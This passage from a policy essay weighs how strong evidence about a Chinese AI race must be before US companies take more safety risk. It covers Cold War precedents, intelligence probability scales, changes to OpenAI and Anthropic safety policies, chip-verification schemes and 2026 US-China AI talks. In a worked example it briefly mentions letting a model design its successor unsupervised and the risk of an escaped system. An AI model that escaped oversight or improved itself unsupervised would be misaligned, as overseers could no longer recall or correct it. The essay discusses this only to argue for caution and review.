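China may also be paying less attention to America than either model assumes. Its ageing workforce, its need for new sources of growth and its long-standing wish to depend less on foreign technology give it reasons of its own to develop AI. Chen quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese technology analyst, who says the United States will not constrain China's progress. The remark, made in a state newspaper, is partly a boast, but if it is true, *q*<sub>H</sub> and *q*<sub>R</sub> are equal and the basic formula is good enough. Even then, with these figures, racing is worthwhile only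 above the earlier threshold of 33 per cent.

In a well-known Cold War case, the Soviet Union did not return American restraint. The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union caught up within about three years and had roughly 1,600 by the mid-1970s. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, summed up the Soviet record for Congress in 1979, saying "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, also grew after Nixon had given up such weapons.

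The United States had limited only the number of its missiles. From 1970 it fitted many of them with several warheads each, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen an American build-up. An offer of restraint can fail because the other side is greedy, doesn't care, or doesn't see any restraint.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships, and would destroy many of them. He invited Moscow to do the same, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, though American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of Gorbachev's promises. Gorbachev also had reasons of his own to act, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and he risked losing control of weapons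 in its republics. Even so, he probably would not have acted so quickly if Bush had not gone first.

### Telling the models apart

Jervis, quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki (a study guide), advised people who argue about an adversary to ask themselves which of its actions would count as evidence for or against their view. The different views of China lead to different predictions.

| If Washington... | Spiral model | Deterrence model | China has its own reasons |
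|---|---|---|---|
| threatens or races harder | China speeds up | China slows down or offers terms | Little changes |
| holds back | China slows down too | China speeds up or demands more | Little changes |

A partial test came when Washington loosened its limits enough to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Chinese leaders kept pressing companies to use domestic hardware. Under the deterrence model, China should have taken the chips and asked for better ones, and under the spiral model it should have relaxed. China seems to have acted more like a country following its own plan. But the concession may not have reassured Beijing much, since Washington could easily withdraw it.

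A better test would be a step that China could see and that would do America little harm if China ignored it. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar method in 1962. One side announces a small concession, carries it out and invites the other side to respond. It makes a larger concession only if the other side does respond. American AI companies might let outside inspectors into their laboratories or delay one large training run by a month, then see whether Chinese companies did anything similar.

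The MIT teaching notes warn against concessions that give a possible aggressor resources that add to its power, because it may then want more. Advanced chips are such a resource. Rendall and colleagues suggest instead sharing ways to keep AI under control, as America shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Some safety techniques also make AI more useful, so America would have to choose carefully what to share, but this would still be much less risky than selling chips.

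A single Chinese response would not prove much. China might delay a training run because it lacked chips, or refuse inspectors because it wanted to protect trade secrets. The best evidence would be a series of responses that tracked American actions, in areas where China had no other reason to change course. Gathering that evidence would take time, and a one-month American delay could be over before Beijing had decided how to interpret it.

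## How a burden of proof could be met in practice

Someone who wants to justify a risk by pointing to China first has to say exactly what they believe and how sure they are. American intelligence analysts have detailed rules for doing this. AI companies' own rules about when a competitor's conduct excuses them from safety measures are much looser.

### Words and numbers

In March 1951 American analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-backed neighbours was a "serious possibility" that year. A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the others who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

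Kent told this story in "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964), where he proposed giving each word a fixed meaning, so that "probable" would mean about 75 per cent. Some colleagues objected that numbers make a guess look precise, and the idea did not become a general rule until long after he retired.

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress told the agencies in 2004 to improve their standards of analysis. The director of national intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. Analysts must now use a fixed scale to describe how likely something is.

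| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who give both a likelihood and their confidence in it must put them in separate sentences, because the two are different. An analyst might put the chance that China is racing at 50 per cent because there is good evidence on both sides, or because there is hardly any evidence. In the second case, the next report could change that estimate a great deal, so a government has more reason to wait for it.

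Directive 203 also requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. If a conclusion depends on an assumption, they must explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong. Where appropriate, they must also list the signs that would change their minds. An analyst who wanted to report an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" in 2017 would have had to say who had described it and consider whether the source had misunderstood China's public plan to lead the world in AI.

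US intelligence agencies published a good example in November 2007. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. They said they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. Two years earlier they had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to build them. Critics complained that the new estimate made Iran look harmless, because a footnote excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, the hardest part of making a bomb, from the definition of "nuclear weapons programme". But because the agencies had published that definition, the critics could dispute it.

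These rules do not bind politicians or company executives. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said of China's efforts to make its own chips that "they are probably many years behind". Kent would have asked how probable this was and how many years Bessent meant. The answers matter because a gap of many years in chips would weaken the case for hurrying.

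### What the companies require of themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards against a danger if another developer builds or releases a system capable of causing the same danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it can "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

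These conditions concern something a competitor has already done, so a forecast about China's plans would not meet them. If a Chinese company had published the model, OpenAI could confirm this fairly easily, since anyone could download and test it. A secret government project would be much harder to confirm. The main weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether its confirmation is rigorous enough.

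Anthropic has changed its rules more. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception for cases where a competitor was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

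In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. According to TIME, Anthropic promises in its new policy to delay if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

| Policy | What the company must establish | Who decides | Who hears about it |
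|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | To loosen its rules: a reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | To lower safeguards: a competitor is passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic | The public and the US government |
| OpenAI, 2025 | To lower safeguards: a competitor has a dangerous system without comparable ones, and lowering them adds little risk | OpenAI | The public |
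| Anthropic, 2026 | To delay: Anthropic is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic's leaders | The public, through regular risk reports |

Anthropic used to need evidence about a competitor before it could relax its rules. Since February 2026, its promise to delay has applied only if it believes it is ahead, so doubt about who is ahead now counts in favour of carrying on. This change made it easier to justify a risk with a claim about a rival, whether or not the rival is Chinese. A defender could say, perhaps rightly, that the old promise was unrealistic and that a company does more good with a rule it will keep.

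Anthropic has since slowed down a little anyway. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the most advanced work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait than 14 days, between 60 and 90. Anyone who defends the shorter wait by pointing to competitors should be able to name one that would overtake Anthropic in the additional 46 to 76 days.

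### Testing an invented claim

Suppose an American company tells the government that a Chinese laboratory is racing to build a system that can do AI research without people, and will finish within six months. The company wants to take more risk in response. How probable the claim must be depends on what the company wants to do.

The figures below are invented. As before, the required probability is the added risk divided by the harm prevented, and a victory for the Chinese laboratory counts as half as bad as a catastrophe.

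| What the company wants to do | Catastrophe risk it adds | Cut in the laboratory's chance of winning | Probability the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard its models better against theft | None | 1 point | Any real chance |
| Cut two weeks from a ten-week safety test | 0.1 points | 1 point | 20% |
| Skip outside testing | 1 point | 4 points | 50% |
| Let its newest model design a successor unsupervised | 4 points | 10 points | 80% |

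The standard of proof rises here because the danger grows faster than the benefit, though in other cases the two may grow in proportion. The last step also calls for more proof because an escaped system may be impossible to recall, whereas the company can run a skipped test next month. A government might therefore require 90 per cent instead of 80.

The first test is a published estimate. Government analysts judge it very likely (90 per cent) that the laboratory's new data centre has enough chips for such a system. If it does, they think it likely (60 per cent) that the laboratory is using the chips to build one, and they give it a roughly even chance (50 per cent) of then finishing in time. Multiplied together, these probabilities make the claim 27 per cent likely. The analysts have low confidence because the second judgement depends on a former employee and two newspaper articles. For now,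 the company could shorten its test but could not do anything riskier.

Next, independent analysts challenge the estimate. They find that both articles quote the same former employee, who left before the data centre opened. They lower the second figure from 60 to 40 per cent, which lowers the probability of the whole claim to 18 per cent. The company can then no longer justify even the shorter test. The analysts need to be given a neutral question, which Team B was not in 1976.

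Rechecking intelligence before acting on it can prevent a serious mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), citing CNN, reports that American analysts used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was wrong. If the account is right, that second reading prevented a confrontation between two nuclear powers. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said he was not aware of the matter.

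The government then says it has secret evidence about the Chinese laboratory. A panel with security clearance reads an intercepted message in which the laboratory's managers assign the new data centre to self-improving AI. The panel raises the second figure to 90 per cent, which brings the probability of the claim to about 41 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). It publishes this number and its level of confidence, but not the message. The company is again allowed to shorten its test, but still not to skip outside testing.

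A closed review needs someone to argue the other side. In some British national security cases, a lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents usually hears only from the government. It approved all four Justice Department applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. In 2019 the department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications.

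The company must also show that no safer option would work as well. Suppose it could save most of the two weeks, without weakening the test, by hiring more testers and giving them more computers. This would cut the Chinese laboratory's chance of winning by 0.8 percentage points at no added risk. Shortening the test would then gain only another 0.2 points, and the probability needed to justify it would rise from 20 to 100 per cent. So the company should keep the full test, even though the panel found the evidence about China fairly persuasive.

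Finally, any permission to take more risk should have an expiry date, which the Manhattan Project lacked. The permission might last 90 days, and it should list the findings that would end it sooner, such as that the data centre mostly serves ordinary business customers. To continue after the expiry date, the company has to make its case again with current evidence.

### The objections from secrecy and speed

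Governments often say that they cannot publish evidence about a rival without revealing how they got it. This is sometimes true, but they can publish more than they usually do. In late 2021 and early 2022, American officials released detailed intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They described Russian plans, gave troop numbers and warned that Moscow might fake incidents as an excuse to invade. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of the same troops. Many people doubted the warnings because they remembered Iraq and the faulty intelligence about its weapons, but Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

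The Ukraine warnings were unusually easy to support because an army on a border is visible, unlike a better training method. A company that reports a Chinese breakthrough may have only a confidential source. It can still identify the source to a panel with security clearances, and the panel can publish its conclusion.

The objection that a review takes too long is harder to answer. If AI can improve itself within weeks, a two-month review may end after the contest is over. A country that holds back during the review also loses time, and one with a three-week lead cannot spare that much. But rushing is dangerous too. US intelligence agencies wrote their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons in about three weeks, because senators wanted it before a vote on the war.

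Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can approve surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to the court within seven days. A similar rule for AI could let a company take small, reversible steps immediately, such as moving staff to an urgent project, and produce its evidence within a week. The rule should not cover irreversible steps, because a refusal a week later would come too late. The government could also keep an up-to-date estimate of China's AI progress, so that a review would start from existing work.

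A defender of racing could object that requiring proof might lead to disaster in an emergency where the danger is grave, the evidence is thin, the necessary step is irreversible and there is no time to check. But without that requirement, anyone who could describe such an emergency convincingly could get permission for anything. A government has to decide which mistake is more likely, and the earlier false alarms about rivals' weapons are a reason to worry about acting on a false claim.

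### What verification could add

A panel that reviews evidence can only work with what spies and journalists find. Verification, which means checking whether a state or company is doing what it says, could give it much more. Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) list ten methods of verifying compliance with an international agreement on AI. Satellite pictures, estimates of electricity use and tips from whistleblowers need no permission from the other side. Inspections need access, and methods that track chips or have them report their own use need special hardware or software.

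Yonadav Shavit described how monitoring computing power might work in "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the records with the training the developer had declared. They could rerun small parts of that training to check the declaration.

Random samples can catch large projects surprisingly well. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden project. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one comes from the project is

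1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Someone who had put the chance of such a project at 50 per cent should lower it to about 5 per cent if the inspectors found nothing. But if the project used only 100 chips, the same inspection would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The calculation also assumes that inspectors know about every chip, which is doubtful when companies smuggle chips and rent them abroad. Mauricio Baker and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements that many of the necessary devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

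Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described another drawback of inspections in a 2020 article on arms control. An inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attacker. Beijing might reasonably fear that American inspectors would learn where to aim missiles or how to copy a Chinese model, and Washington would have the same fears about Chinese inspectors.

Checks inside American companies are easier to arrange. In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside specialists with almost the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

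Embedded evaluators can test the part of the rival argument that concerns the company itself, though they cannot find out what China is doing. A company that says it is more careful than Chinese developers would have to let someone compare what it says with what it does. Evaluators could also check whether the company believes its own warnings. If its staff privately expect Chinese laboratories to be a year behind, the company should not tell Congress that those laboratories are about to win.

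Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. An evaluator may hesitate to offend the company that invited it. Amodei compares his proposal to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers. Even with those powers, Federal Reserve supervisors who had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank did not make the bank fix them before it failed in 2023. AI evaluators would need at least the right to report to a government body that can act.

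### The US-China dialogue

The Chinese and US governments have begun exchanging information. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

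At their September summit, Trump and Xi left open the most important details of the dialogue and the incident channel. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Huxiu describes a disagreement over who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, with China insisting on equal treatment. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

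Bessent had hoped for more from the November summit in Shenzhen. In a speech beforehand, he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials could then learn how seriously Chinese laboratories test their models instead of assuming the laboratories are reckless.

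Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it precisely. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for coordination on safety. The clearest result was the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work.

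It is unclear whether the dialogue also met separately. On 24 November, Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session or of any exchange of testing methods. Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The incident channel could still provide some evidence about China's intentions. If Beijing used it to report an accident that embarrassed a Chinese company, it would be giving up something to reduce a shared danger. A government determined to win whatever the risk would be less likely to do that. Silence would be weak evidence, because China might have had no incidents, might not have noticed them, or might define them differently. Neither country has promised to let the other check its reports.

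### Present conduct and future intentions

Even perfect inspections would only reveal what China is doing now. In September 1962, Kent's office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because it had never done anything similar. The first missiles were already arriving. American spy planes photographed the launch sites a month later, so analysts no longer had to predict whether Soviet leaders would send missiles.

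Good information about conduct can also leave people divided about intentions. French intelligence knew about the Russian troops around Ukraine in early 2022 but thought Russia probably would not invade because its losses would be too great. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later said that the Americans had been right. The French had good reason to expect extremely heavy losses, and Russia did suffer them. But they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin would see the prospect of those losses as they did.

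Anyone making a claim about China should specify whether it concerns conduct or intentions. Satellite images or an inspector could help to confirm that China has put 100,000 chips in one data centre. No inspection can prove that China will use them to dominate the world, because that is a prediction about decisions Chinese leaders may not have made yet. A government may still have to act on such predictions, but it should give them as probabilities and not let strong evidence about the chips make it overconfident about how China will use them.

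Verification can give early warning, which makes it less important to know a rival's intentions. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this approach. Its limits were meant to increase the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, and its inspections were meant to reveal any attempt early. The negotiators did not have to agree on whether Iran's leaders wanted a bomb, because other countries would have time to respond if Iran tried to build one.

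The same could work for AI if dangerous systems continue to need huge numbers of chips. Suppose monitoring would reveal a giant Chinese training run four months before it could finish, and America would need three months to respond. America could then hold back until it detected the run and still have a month to spare. It would get no warning if a small team found a much cheaper method or if China stole a finished American model. So to rely on early warning, America would have to guard its models against theft and keep checking how many chips a dangerous system needs.
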